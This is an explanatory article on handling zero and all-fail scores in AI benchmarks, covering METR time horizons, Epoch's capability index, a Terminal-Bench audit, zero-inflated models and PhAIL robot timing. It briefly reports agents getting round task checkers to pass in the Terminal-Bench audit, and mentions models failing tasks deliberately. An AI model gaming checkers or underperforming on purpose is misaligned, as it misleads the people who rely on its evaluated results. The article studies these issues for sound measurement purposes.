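A shared slope would also help when a model fails every task. The tester could take the slope from models that pass some tasks and use it to calculate a definite upper bound, such as 9.5 seconds for a slope of 1 in the 100-task example. The bound would depend on whether the weak model has the same slope as the others, which the tester can't check from its failures.

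In that example, a model with a five-second horizon would fail all 100 tasks 20% of the time if its slope were 1, but only 0.2% of the time if its slope were 0.6, as in the fit for Opus 4.6. A tester who used 0.6 when the true slope was 1 would get an upper bound of 1.4 seconds and wrongly rule out the model's actual horizon. Even if a shared slope predicts well on average across many models, it may not suit the weakest one.

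### The suite in late 2026

METR's suite later became too easy for the strongest models. Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a further update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The strongest models therefore also have an all-fail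 result, and METR would need easier design tasks to find out how close they came to succeeding.

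## Zero scores in the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR had to write new tasks before it could measure GPT-2. Epoch AI instead combines models' existing scores on many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model that scores zero on a hard benchmark can still be placed on the scale using its scores on easier ones. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index draws on 59 benchmarks and gives values for 264 models. It does not include GPT-2 because it leaves out models released before 2023, for which data are sparse.

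### One scale from many benchmarks

The index uses the two-parameter formula with a whole benchmark in place of an item:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha(C-D))}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's expected score, $C$ is its capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope. The fit estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. Models that have taken several of the same benchmarks link those benchmarks, just as students who answered both easier and regular questions linked the two kinds in NAEP.

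*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first fitted this formula by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. The current index uses a Bayesian fit with flat priors on capability and difficulty, which treat all values in a very wide range as equally plausible before the scores are taken into account. Unlike TIMSS, which predicts a student's ability partly from background data, the index does not use a model's size, developer or release date. Each model's published value is the mean of its posterior distribution.

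The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched.

An earlier version of the index, fitted to 39 benchmarks, shows how results on other benchmarks can separate models that score zero on one. In data published by Epoch AI, several models have a score of 0.00, to two decimal places, on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Their index values range from 127 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 134 for Mistral Medium 3. On OTIS Mock AIME, an easier set of competition problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 4% and Mistral Medium 3 scored 32%.

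### Three defences against the floor

Models can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so Epoch AI rescales benchmark scores to put chance performance at zero. With four options per question, 25% becomes 0% and 40% becomes 20%. Luck still affects scores near zero. Two models that guess blindly might score 24% and 28%, which become slightly less than zero and 4%.

Epoch AI then clips the scores, raising any below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowering any above 0.999 to 0.999. It does this because the fit describes scores with a beta distribution, which covers only values strictly between 0 and 1. *Extended-support beta regression for [0, 1] responses* (Kosmidis and Zeileis, 2024) explains that a single score of exactly 0 or 1 makes the likelihood of such a model zero, infinite or undefined, however large the sample. After clipping, the two guessing models score 0.001 and 0.04.

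Finally, Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A model that fails everything therefore gets no index value, however many benchmarks it has taken, and neither does a model that scores 5% on everything. Wright and Douglas similarly dropped people with extreme scores before estimation. Epoch AI's indices for particular domains, such as mathematics, require only two scores between 5% and 95%.

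Models that meet the four-score rule keep all their scores, including any clipped zeros, and those zeros affect their index values.

### What one clipped zero does

The simplest way to convert a clipped zero into a capability is to set the expected score to 0.001 and solve the formula:

$$C - D = \frac{\ln(0.001/0.999)}{\alpha} = -\frac{6.91}{\alpha}$$

This puts the model 33 points below the difficulty of ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21, and 86 points below that of WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08. Both distances are large, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are only 20 points apart. They also depend on the clipping limit, and a limit of 0.0001 would increase them to 44 and 115 points. These calculations and the others below are new and do not come from Epoch AI.

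The index does not solve the formula this way. For each possible capability, it calculates how likely the observed score would be, allowing for noise:

$$\text{score} \sim \mathrm{Beta}\bigl(\mu\nu,\ (1-\mu)\nu\bigr), \qquad \nu = \frac{1-4\sigma^2}{4\sigma^2}$$

The noise, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%. The fit estimates it separately for each benchmark, and the prior for a typical benchmark is centred on 0.1. At that value $\nu$ is 24, and the likelihood of a score of 0.001 is greatest when

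$$\psi(24\mu) - \psi(24(1-\mu)) = \ln\frac{0.001}{0.999}$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The solution is an expected score of about 1.2%, which puts the model 21 points below ARC-AGI's difficulty or 55 points below WeirdML's.

The peak is above 0.1% because a beta distribution with a very low mean is extremely lopsided. If a model's expected score were 0.1%, the distribution would put 93% of its scores below 0.1%, so a score that high would be slightly surprising. Clipping raises all lower scores to 0.1%, but the fit treats 0.1% as a measured score and counts the absence of lower scores as evidence against very low capability.

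The peak's position depends on the benchmark's noise, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is 0.05, the peak is at an expected score of 0.4%, which is 26 points below ARC-AGI's difficulty. When $\sigma$ is 0.2, it is at 3.7%, or 15 points below. The same zero can therefore suggest capabilities about ten points apart, depending on how erratically other models score on the benchmark.

### The Tobit model

Economists have a standard treatment for measurements that pile up at a limit. James Tobin developed it in 1958 to study household spending on durable goods, since many households spend nothing on them in a given year. The Tobit model assumes an underlying quantity, $Y^*$, that follows a normal distribution and can fall below zero. The data show $Y^*$ when it is positive and 0 when it is not. The likelihood treats the two kinds of observation differently:

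$$L = \prod_{y_i = 0} P(Y_i^* \le 0) \prod_{y_i > 0} f(y_i)$$

In the Tobit likelihood, a positive observation contributes the density at its measured value, $f(y_i)$, and a zero contributes the probability that the underlying quantity is at or below the limit. Ordinary least squares treats the zeros as exact values, which biases its estimates, as *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification* (2026) explains. The Tobit model corrects this bias only if its assumptions hold, so the paper recommends testing them before drawing conclusions.

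Kosmidis and Zeileis apply the same reasoning to a study in which 13 of 44 children got perfect scores on a reading test. In their view, a perfect score shows that a child's ability was high enough to complete every task. A popular alternative, similar to the index's clipping, is to move the scores slightly inwards so that a beta model can be fitted to them. When Kosmidis and Zeileis increased the size of that adjustment from a millionth to a tenth, the evidence that IQ was related to reading differently in dyslexic children went from weak to strong.

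### Censoring the zero

A censored version of the index could keep the beta distribution and change only the term for a clipped zero. In place of the density at 0.001, it would use the probability of a score at or below 0.001:

$$L_{\text{zero}}(C) = P(\text{score} \le 0.001) = F\bigl(0.001;\ \mu\nu,\ (1-\mu)\nu\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the cumulative beta distribution. The table compares the two treatments for a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and noise of 0.1.

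| Expected score | Points below the benchmark's difficulty | Likelihood if 0.001 is a measurement (peak = 100%) | Likelihood if 0.001 is a censoring limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 14 | 11% | 1% |
| 1.2% | 21 | 100% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 33 | 20% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 44 | 2% | 99% |

Both treatments give a low likelihood to an ability that predicts a score of 10%, but they differ for weaker models. The clipped likelihood is about 45 times higher at 21 points below the benchmark's difficulty than at 44 points below, while the censored likelihood is higher at 44 points below. The censored likelihood gives an upper bound on ability but no estimate, like the likelihood for 20 failed programming problems. A model with an expected score above 3.4% would score this low less than 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the model is at least 16 points below the benchmark's difficulty.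 With a slope of 0.08, it is at least 42 points below.

The appropriate censoring limit depends on the number of questions, but the index clips scores at 0.001 on every benchmark. On a benchmark with 50 questions, one correct answer gives a score of 2%, so a zero shows only that the underlying score is probably below about 1%. For a slope of 0.21, raising the limit to 0.01 would loosen the upper bound on ability from 16 points below the benchmark's difficulty to 12 points below.

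Kosmidis and Zeileis avoid choosing a limit by hand. Their model stretches the beta distribution a little beyond 0 and 1, then counts everything below 0 as 0 and everything above 1 as 1. They estimate the amount of stretch from the data. With no stretch the model is the ordinary beta model, and with a very large stretch it becomes a Tobit model with limits at both ends.

The original least-squares index came closer to treating a zero as censored. If a model scores 0, lowering its expected score from 1% to 0.1% reduces the squared error by only about 0.0001. Ho and colleagues report an average squared error of about 0.01, so the fit hardly distinguished between capabilities far below a benchmark. They also tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. Every capability below the point where that line rises above 0% has a predicted score of exactly zero, so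 a zero fits all of them equally well. The straight line explained 87% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86%, so the benchmark data gave little reason to prefer either shape near the floor. The beta distribution made the index more sensitive to differences between very low scores, but clipped zeros contain no such differences.

### When other benchmarks locate the model

Because of the four-score rule, a clipped zero is never the only evidence about a model in the index. Near the floor, the clipped likelihood is roughly the censored likelihood multiplied by the expected score, so clipping gives a higher estimate than censoring. If the model's capability otherwise has a standard error of $s$ points, the difference is about $\alpha s^2$ points.

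Suppose other benchmarks place a model 33 points below a hard benchmark with a slope of 0.21, so that its expected score there is 0.1%. A zero is then the expected result and should barely change the estimate. But the clipped zero raises the estimate by 0.2 points if the other benchmarks give a standard error of 1 point, by 0.8 points if the standard error is 2, and by 2.9 points if it is 4. A censored zero would lower the estimate by less than 0.3 points in all three cases.

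A zero lowers the estimate much more when the model's other scores predicted a much better result, whether the zero is clipped or censored. For example, if the other benchmarks predict a score of 10%, with a standard error of 2 points, a clipped zero lowers the estimate by 3.4 points and a censored zero lowers it by 3.9.

For most models, then, one clipped zero is a minor problem, but the effects of several can add up. With a standard error of 2 points, ten zeros on benchmarks 33 points above a model would raise its estimate by about six points, more than the five points that once corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. These examples hold the benchmarks' difficulties, slopes and noise fixed. The real fit adjusts them along with the model's estimate, so some of the distortion could affect those values instead.

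The four-score rule prevents a worse error. Without it, a model with clipped zeros on four benchmarks of equal difficulty, each with a slope of 0.21, would get an estimate 21 points below the benchmarks, with a standard error of only about 2.3 points. The estimate would be the same whether the model's true capability was 25 points below the benchmarks or 250. Censoring the zeros would remove the false precision, but with a flat prior the estimate would then depend mainly on the lowest capability the prior allows, so leaving the model out is better than publishing either estimate.

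### Which capabilities a benchmark can resolve

Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Like a sensor, a benchmark works only within a certain range, in this case a range of capability. A benchmark's sensitivity curve shows, for each level of capability, how uncertain an estimate based on that benchmark alone would be.

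To draw the curve, the tester divides the noise in the scores by the rate at which the expected score rises with capability. With the index's noise formula, the uncertainty in points is

$$\text{SE}(C) \approx \frac{2\sigma\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}{\alpha\,\mu(1-\mu)} = \frac{2\sigma}{\alpha\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

This is the whole-benchmark equivalent of test information for single items. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, and the figures assume noise of 0.1 for both, so comparing them shows the effect of the slope.

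| Points below difficulty | Expected score, ARC-AGI | Uncertainty, ARC-AGI | Expected score, WeirdML | Uncertainty, WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.9 points | 50% | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 11% | 3.1 points | 31% | 5.4 points |
| 20 | 1.5% | 7.9 points | 17% | 6.7 points |
| 30 | 0.2% | 22 points | 8% | 9.1 points |
| 40 | 0.02% | 64 points | 4% | 13 points |

ARC-AGI gives a more precise estimate than WeirdML for models within about 18 points of its difficulty, and WeirdML is more precise for models further away. If a tester can accept an uncertainty of 10 points, ARC-AGI covers capabilities from about 123 to 168 and WeirdML from about 112 to 178. The curves rise in the same way above the difficulty, where models get nearly everything right. The formula is an approximation that works best for middling scores, so the largest figures in the table show little more than that the benchmark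 can't estimate the model's capability.

The curves also explain the range in the four-score rule. The uncertainty is 1.7 times its minimum at an expected score of 10% or 90%, 2.3 times at the domain indices' limits of 5% and 95%, and five times at 1%. A model that meets the rule therefore has at least four scores in the range where benchmarks measure ability fairly well.

New, hard benchmarks have the reverse problem, because most of the models that have taken them score close to zero. These scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think this made their fit somewhat overestimate the benchmarks' difficulties. Scores this low also can't determine a benchmark's slope, and without the slope they can't be used to estimate how far the benchmark's difficulty is above the models' abilities. The four-score rule doesn't solve this, because a model can have many middling scores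 on other benchmarks while its near-zero score on a hard one still provides little information about that benchmark.

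## Terminal-Bench tasks that no model passed

A task that every model fails may be very hard, or it may be broken so that no answer would pass. Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal, has many tasks that every model fails. An audit from September 2026 was an attempt to separate the hard ones from the broken ones.

### Difficulty with no upper limit

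Under the Rasch formula, if every model fails a task, the failures give a lower bound on the task's difficulty but no upper bound or best estimate. Similarly, if a model fails every task, the failures give an upper bound on its ability but no lower bound or best estimate.

Agents have tried one Terminal-Bench task, iron-codex, 33 times without passing. If all 33 attempts were independent and came from agents of equal ability $\theta$, the lower bound on the task's difficulty $b$ would be

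$$\bigl(1+e^{-(b-\theta)}\bigr)^{-33} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b - \theta = 2.35$$

The task's difficulty would be at least 2.35 logits above the agents' ability, at 95% confidence. It could just as well be 10 or 100 logits above. The real bound is probably lower than 2.35, because an agent's repeated attempts at one task usually end the same way.

Software can still report a finite difficulty for a task that no model passed. In *GIM*, every model failed the items with difficulties above 5 logits, while the strongest model's ability is only 1.63. The difficulties are finite because the scoring method raises every zero to 0.001 before the fit.

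### The audit

In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues examined the records from building Terminal-Bench 3, which cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials. Of these, 21,219 were ordinary attempts by agents. The rest were controls, like a chemist's tests of a method on a sample known to contain the substance (a positive control) and on a blank (a negative control).

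Each Terminal-Bench task has a checker, a program that decides whether an attempt passes. The positive control is a reference solution written by the task's author. If the checker rejects it, the solution, the checker or the task is faulty. The negative control is an empty solution, which the checker should reject. The testers also told agents to pass by any means available, to find out whether the checker would accept an attempt that hadn't done the task.

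There were 125 tasks that no agent had passed in an ordinary attempt. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues put each one in the first category below that applied.

| Category | Rule | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference solution | The checker rejects the reference solution | 14 |
| Infrastructure failure | At least half of the agents' failures came from infrastructure | 8 |
| Passable only by defeating the checker | A saved file shows how an agent got round the checker | 4 |
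| Certified unsolved | The reference solution passed every recorded run | 78 |
| Unresolved | The evidence fits none of the other categories | 21 |

Iron-codex is in the certified group. Its reference solution passes, infrastructure did not cause most of the failures, and the median failed attempt produced about 275,000 output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). That is 11 times the median for the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens on the harder tasks that agents did pass. The agents clearly did a lot of work, but the token count doesn't show whether they were working on the intended problem or installing software.

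The task pipeline-tied-weights also has a pass rate of 0%, but all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work. They therefore provide no evidence about the task's difficulty, and the lower bound that 18 real failures would give does not apply.

### What the controls can miss

Agents may not have had a fair chance at a task even if its reference solution works. Six of the eight tasks in the infrastructure category had a passing reference run. For example, the reference solution doesn't need a connection to an AI model, so it can succeed when that connection keeps failing.

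The task author's own solution can also pass when the instructions leave out something essential, because the author already knows what is missing. Reviewers rejected some proposed tasks for this reason. On average, agents had passed ambiguous or underspecified proposals 17% of the time, broken or unpredictable ones 18% of the time, and those that were too hard or had too narrow a checker 10% of the time. A low pass rate therefore does little to show what is wrong with a task.

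Lue Chee Lip and colleagues suggest testing for missing information by giving agents a series of hints. If an agent passes after a small hint, it may have lacked information rather than ability. The hints would also create easier versions of the task, which could help show how far an agent is from solving the original. Nobody has yet run this experiment on the 125 tasks.

Only 25 of the 78 certified tasks had two or more reference runs. The other 53 had one, which is weak evidence that a task works reliably. If a checker accepted a correct solution only half the time, a single reference run would have a 50% chance of passing, and two runs would have a 25% chance of both passing.

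The labels are also uncertain. In a check of 53 disputed trials, the majority verdict of an automated panel matched the human label in 41. Changing the threshold for infrastructure failure moved only one to three tasks between categories, so the overall split is more reliable than the label on any one task.

The 21 unresolved tasks may be sound. The published counts imply that none of them has a recorded pass by its reference solution, so running those solutions would be an easy way to learn more. One of the four tasks in the checker category has a reference solution that passed, so it can be solved legitimately, and the agents' failures on it may still be informative.

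Broken reference solutions and infrastructure failures affect 22 tasks, or 3% of all scored tasks but 18% of those that no agent passed. Broken tasks build up in this group because a working task leaves it as soon as one agent succeeds, so a benchmark's last unsolved tasks most need checking. If future models solved half of the 78 certified tasks and nobody repaired the 22, broken tasks would make up 26% of those still unsolved.

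### Zero-inflated models

A structural zero is a failure that would have occurred at any level of ability. It can affect a whole test as well as a single task. For example, if the test software discards everything a model submits, even a perfect model will fail every item.

Statisticians handle this possibility with zero-inflated models. Kuha, Zhang and Steele (2021), in *Latent variable models for multivariate dyadic data with zero inflation*, distinguish them from two other treatments of data with many zeros. A censoring model, such as the Tobit model, treats every zero as censored. A hurdle model describes the zeros separately from the other values. A zero-inflated model assumes that some zeros are structural and the rest are ordinary. For a test, this gives

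$$P(\text{all fail}) = s + (1-s)\,L(\theta)$$

Here $s$ is the probability of a structural zero, and $L(\theta)$ is the probability under an ordinary item response model that a test taker of ability $\theta$ fails every item. The ordinary model is the special case $s = 0$.

For the 20 programming problems, $L(\theta)$ is $(1+e^{\theta})^{-20}$, and the upper bound without structural zeros was −1.82. To find the bound for another value of $s$, the tester sets the whole expression to 5%:

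$$L(\theta) = \frac{0.05 - s}{1 - s}$$

The bounds in the table are new calculations from this formula.

| Chance of a structural zero | Upper bound after 20 failures | Upper bound after 200 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.82 | −4.19 |
| 2% | −1.66 | −4.04 |
| 4% | −1.36 | −3.77 |
| 4.9% | −0.89 | −3.36 |
| 5% or more | none | none |

Small values of $s$ hardly change the 95% bound, but when $s$ is 5% there is no bound. $L(\theta)$ can't be negative, so the chance of an all-fail result is never below $s$. With $s$ at 5%, even a perfect model would fail every item in one run out of 20, so the tester can't rule out a perfect model at 95% confidence. More items don't help, because the same fault would make the model fail those too. The tester could still report a bound at lower confidence. With $s$ at 5%, the 90% bound after 20 failures is −1.84.

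Faults that affect items separately distort the estimate much less than one fault in shared software, because they are unlikely to break every item at once. Suppose each of the 20 items independently has a 20% chance of being broken. The chance of passing an item is then 80% of what the Rasch formula gives, and the upper bound rises only from −1.82 to −1.56. Even with a 50% chance, the bound would be −0.95. A tester who finds a few broken items can correct for them, but also needs to check whether the items share a cause of failure.

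### Why one record cannot reveal a structural zero

A single record of all failures fits two explanations perfectly. The set-up may make every attempt fail, in which case the model could have any ability, or the set-up may work and the model's ability may be extremely low. No statistical method can distinguish between these explanations using that record alone.

Suppose the tester knows that $s$ is 5%. If the model's ability is −1, an all-fail result is 97% likely to be structural, because such a model would rarely fail 20 working items. For Model A, at −3, the probability is 12%, and for Model B, at −10, it is 5%. To judge whether the zero was structural, the tester would need to know the model's ability, which is what the test was meant to measure.

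Moriña, Puig and Navarro (2021) show in *Analysis of zero inflated dichotomous variables from a Bayesian perspective* that the problem can persist with many people if each gives only one yes-or-no answer. Of the 1,564 workers they studied, 27% had gone to work while sick. About 61% had not been ill during the study period, so their zeros were structural. Of the 39% who had been ill, 70% had gone to work. The yes-or-no answers determine only the product of these two proportions, which would also be 27% if every worker had been ill and 27% had gone in.

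Moriña and colleagues separated the two proportions by using priors based on outside information, under which at most half of the workers had been ill and at least half of those had gone to work. Their estimates, 37% and 74%, were close to the true values. But the intervals, 27% to 49% and 55% to 99%, covered almost everything the priors allow once the product is known, so the data determined little beyond the product.

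### Evidence from many test takers

When a test has several items, the tester can use the results of people who pass at least one to estimate how ability varies and predict how many people should fail every item. If more people fail every item than predicted, that suggests structural zeros.

For example, suppose 1,000 test takers attempt the 20 problems and their abilities follow a standard normal distribution. About six should fail every item. If 5% of the tests were broken, about 56 would fail every item, and the tester could estimate $s$ from the excess.

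This estimate depends on the assumed distribution of ability. If every test worked but 5% of the test takers had an ability of −10, about 56 people would again fail everything, and the other results would look the same. A model with a separate class for structural zeros would fit both populations equally well. Even if 50 of the 56 zeros were structural, we could not tell from the records which 50 they were.

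Researchers built zero-inflated item response models mainly for questionnaires, where this ambiguity can matter less. Kuha and colleagues analysed a British survey of 14,873 adults about eight kinds of help they might give to parents they didn't live with. About 57% gave none, more than standard models could account for. The zero-inflated model adds a group of people who answer "no" to all eight questions regardless of their general tendency to help.

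*IRT modeling in the presence of zero-inflation with application to psychiatric disorder severity* points out that in psychiatry, much of a sample may have no symptoms of a disorder. *Matching IRT Models to Patient-Reported Outcomes Constructs* explains that zero-inflated models suit cases where a trait such as depression applies to only part of the population. In those cases a structural zero means that the person doesn't have the disorder, whereas in an AI test it usually means that the measurement is faulty.

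*Testing for Item Level Disparities Using Zero-Inflation Models in NAFS*, a 2026 conference paper, applied one of these models to ability testing in sixth-grade mathematics. Adding a zero-inflated group improved the fit and reduced bias in the ability estimates. But the better fit doesn't explain why some pupils scored zero. They may not have known any of the mathematics or may not have tried.

### Covariates

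The tester can also use covariates, which are other recorded facts about each test. Suppose heavy server traffic makes runs crash but doesn't affect a model's ability. If zeros become more common when traffic is heavy, the extra zeros must come from crashes.

Tomo, Eguchi and Yoneoka (2026), in *Zero-Inflated Logistic Regression Models with Shared Design*, explain when this can work. A zero-inflated logistic regression has one part that predicts ordinary success and another that predicts whether a structural zero occurs. A model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters predict exactly the same data. An earlier proof shows that zero-inflated logistic regression is identifiable under certain conditions, one of which is that some continuous covariate, which could be server traffic, appears in only one of the two parts.

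Analysts who don't know which covariates belong in which part of the model often put all of them in both. Tomo and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the data then determine two sets of coefficients but not which set belongs to which part. Their example outcome was whether people said they had been diagnosed with diabetes. Some zeros were misleading, since 21% of respondents whose blood test was in the diabetic range reported no diagnosis.

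Two solutions fitted the survey answers equally well. Older people were either more likely to have diabetes but less likely to report it, or less likely to have it but more likely to report it. Medical knowledge favours the first solution.

Covariates do not help if every result is a failure. Tomo and colleagues give a condition under which the statistical model has no maximum-likelihood estimate, and a data set containing only failures always meets it.

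### Controls and easy items

Controls give more direct evidence, because they check whether the set-up works without relying on the model's ability. *Zero Inflation as a Missing Data Problem* (Phung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides a theory for this. Its example is a hospital record that counts a patient as free of a bloodstream infection when nobody has enough information to know. The paper treats such a zero as a missing value that looks like a real zero, and proves that the true values can't be recovered without further assumptions, even if values go missing purely at random.

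An analyst can recover the true values using an imperfect indicator of which zeros are false, if the analyst knows the indicator's error rates and can assume that the indicator depends only on whether the value was really observed. If the error rates are unknown, the analyst can generally find only a range of possible answers.

A control run can serve as this indicator. Suppose a scripted solution passes in 98% of working set-ups and in 10% of broken ones, and that it fails in 6.4% of a large number of runs. The chance of a structural zero then follows from

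$$0.90s + 0.02(1-s) = 0.064 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 0.05$$

When the control passes in a run, the chance that the set-up is broken falls from 5% to about 0.5%. A model that fails all 20 problems in that run gets an upper bound of −1.78, nearly the same as if structural zeros were impossible. One successful control can therefore give a bound that extra failures could not, however many there were.

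An easy item that the model passes is an even stronger check on the set-up. The model must have received the problem, produced an answer in an acceptable form and had it accepted. A fault that blocks every answer would have made this impossible, so the likelihood of a record with a pass is

$$(1-s)\,L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

The factor $1-s$ is the same for every ability, so it doesn't affect the estimate. When the model passed one item of difficulty −3 and failed the 20 harder ones, its estimated ability was −3.46, whether $s$ was 1% or 50% before the test. However, the easy item must have a sound checker. If the checker also accepts an empty solution, the pass isn't evidence of ability, so a negative control is particularly useful here.

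Failure on the easy item is harder to interpret, because the model may be too weak to pass it. A scripted solution avoids this ambiguity but doesn't test the model's own connection to the software, so the two checks work well together.

Each hard item needs its own reference run, because passing an easy item doesn't prove that the hard items work. If ten of the 20 hard problems were broken, the correct estimate from the remaining items would be −2.96, half a logit higher. If all 20 were broken, the only valid result would be one pass on an easy item, which puts no upper limit on ability.

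The easy items should also use the same software and answer format as the hard ones. GPT-3's successes on METR's shortest tasks, for example, could not show that it was able to use the tools the longer tasks required.

Some reasons for failure depend on the model's behaviour. A model may refuse the harder tasks, fail deliberately, or be given a prompt that doesn't bring out what it can do. It could still pass every easy item, and a reference solution would still work. The chance of deliberate failure might rise with ability, but the zero-inflated formula here assumes that $s$ is the same for every model.

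### Missing answers

If the tester knows that a fault prevented an answer, the simplest solution is to record the answer as missing, as *GIM* does with empty responses. Each of GIM's 53 configurations is a model with a setting for how long it reasons. The share of empty responses per configuration ranges from 0% to about 13%, with a median of 1.1%.

Counting these empty responses as failures can make a model look worse when it reasons for longer, because long answers are more likely to hit a time limit. When GPT 5.4 moved from the "High" to the "X-High" reasoning setting, its average score fell from 62.0% to 61.6%. When the empty responses are treated as missing, its estimated ability rises from 1.21 to 1.23 between the same two settings. The rise is within the margin of error, so it doesn't prove that the extra reasoning helped, but the fall in the average score is weak evidence that it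 hurt. Tomo and colleagues proved that ignoring structural zeros can reverse the apparent direction of an effect in this way.

When a model passes nothing, leaving out missing answers weakens the upper bound on its ability. If five of the 20 answers never arrived, only 15 real failures remain, and the bound rises from −1.82 to −1.51. If no answers arrived, the tester can't set an upper bound.

Empty responses can come from the model as well as the infrastructure. In GIM, the smallest and most heavily compressed models also returned many empty responses, often because their output collapsed or became unstable. These failures are at least partly due to the model, so treating them as missing data overstates its practical ability.

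Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 equally difficult items, fails 57 and returns nothing for 13. Its estimated ability relative to those items is −0.64 if the 13 count as missing data and −0.85 if they count as failures. A tester who can't find out why the answers are empty should report both figures.

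## A robot benchmark that counts unfinished attempts

When a time limit ends an attempt, the tester knows how long the model worked without succeeding. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long something takes to happen, can use that information even if the model never succeeded. *PhAIL*, a benchmark from May 2026, applies this method to robots.

In PhAIL, a robot arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another. Each run, called an episode, has several items to move, and the robot has 30 seconds per item. Four AI models controlled the arm after training on the same 13 hours of demonstrations. For comparison, people operated the arm remotely in 396 episodes.

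### Successes, unfinished attempts and hard failures

The benchmark times each item from the previous successful placement. Suppose a robot places one item after 20 seconds and another 30 seconds later, then runs out of time 45 seconds into the third. Its record is 20 seconds, 30 seconds and "longer than 45 seconds". The last entry is right-censored because the robot might have succeeded if the episode had continued.

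A hard failure is one the robot can't recover from, such as dropping an item outside the workspace or triggering a safety stop. PhAIL gives it an infinite time to success, whereas an unfinished attempt has an unknown time that could be finite. The distinction matters here because 64% to 89% of episodes ran out of time, depending on the model, while the models dropped only about 4% to 6% of items outside the workspace.

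### The survival curve

A survival curve shows the share of attempts that have not yet had the event by each moment. In PhAIL the event is success, so "surviving" means still not having placed the item. The benchmark estimates the curve with the Kaplan–Meier method:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $d_j$ is the number of successes at time $t_j$, and $n_j$ is the number of attempts that had neither succeeded nor been cut off before then.

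Suppose a robot makes five attempts at a task. Three succeed, at 10, 20 and 40 seconds, the tester stops one at 30 seconds, and one is a hard failure. This and the other worked examples below are new calculations.

| Time of success | Attempts still counted | Share not yet successful afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 | 80% |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 60% |
| 40 seconds | 2 | 30% |

The calculation includes the stopped attempt at 10 and 20 seconds and then drops it. This amounts to assuming that it would have gone like the two attempts that lasted longer, one of which succeeded. The hard failure stays in the calculation permanently, so the curve levels off above zero.

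An ordinary average of the times would be infinite, because one of them is. PhAIL uses the restricted mean instead, which is the average time spent without success up to a cap $\tau$. It equals the area under the survival curve:

$$\text{RMST}(\tau) = \int_0^{\tau} S(t)\,dt$$

With a cap of 60 seconds, the five attempts have a restricted mean of 36 seconds. Counting the stopped attempt as a success at 30 seconds would lower the mean to 32, and counting it as a hard failure would raise the mean to 38. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) warns about the first error, which systematically underestimates waits.

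If we add an episode in which the robot worked for 60 seconds and placed nothing, the restricted mean rises from 36 to about 41 seconds. The new episode has no success time, so it adds no downward step to the curve, but it makes each existing step smaller. A tester who averaged only the recorded placement times would leave this episode out.

If a robot never succeeds, its curve stays at 100% and its restricted mean equals the cap. The cap then determines the score, much as the clipping limit affected zeros in Epoch's index.

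### What PhAIL found

PhAIL's headline score is human-relative throughput, which is the human's restricted mean time divided by the robot's, with times capped at 240 seconds. PhAIL calculates this ratio for each of the four objects and averages the results.

| Controller | Restricted mean time per item | 95% interval | Human-relative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 10.5 s | 10.3–10.8 s | 100% |
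| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 69.0–86.4 s | 13.3% |
| OpenPI π0.5 | 77.7 s | 69.2–87.0 s | 13.8% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 85.8–117.6 s | 10.5% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 147.0–185.6 s | 6.4% |

The best models took about seven times as long as the human operators. A robot that worked for 240 seconds at a time and never placed anything would still score about 4.4% (10.5 divided by 240), so SmolVLA's 6.4% is only about two percentage points above complete failure.

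The choice of summary changed which model came first. OpenPI led on human-relative throughput, while GR00T had the lowest restricted mean and the highest success rate within 30 seconds (51%, against 47% for OpenPI and 44% for ACT). ACT was the most likely to beat a randomly chosen human time, at 13%, because it had more very fast placements than the other models, but it did worse on slow ones. None of the tests distinguished OpenPI from GR00T.

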